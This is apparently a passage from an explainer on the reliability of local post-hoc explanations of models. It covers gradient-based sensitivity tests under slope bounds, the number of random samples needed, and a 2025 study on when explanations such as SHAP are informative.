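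Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to tell whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the range of changes to the feature is small enough. How small depends on the model. No single range works for all differentiable models, because a model can be flat at the input and become steep just beyond it. A single range does work for all models whose slope changes by at most β per unit. For these models, any range up to ε/(2β) is small enough to separate average slopes above ε from those below ε/2.

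For larger changes, the user can run the model at several random nearby values. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and the output never changes faster than one unit per unit of the feature. By the paper's formula, each random value misses such an effect with probability 0.6, so five runs find it more than 90% of the time. If the largest change is at the edge of the range, reaching that rate takes eleven runs. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that change together, to roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. The same limit on how fast the output changes does not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable here.

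In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask the more general question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone doesn't. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, since learning something about a tiny region around the input is enough.

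The gradient fails even this test if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at the input can change without changing the output at any sampled point. It passes if the gradient can change only at a limited rate. SHAP with marginal averaging passes for decision trees of limited depth. It fails when depth is unlimited, even for sums of one-feature trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly, because one cannot infer anything about the contribution at the next value from the contribution at this one.

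Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about how simple or stable the model is. In the running model, the output at (1, 1) is 5, the gradient there is (5, 3), and the gradient changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. A user who knows all this can work out that the output at (1.1, 1.1) must lie between 5.77 and 5.83, and it is in fact 5.83. Without the limit on how fast the gradient changes, the output there could have any value.
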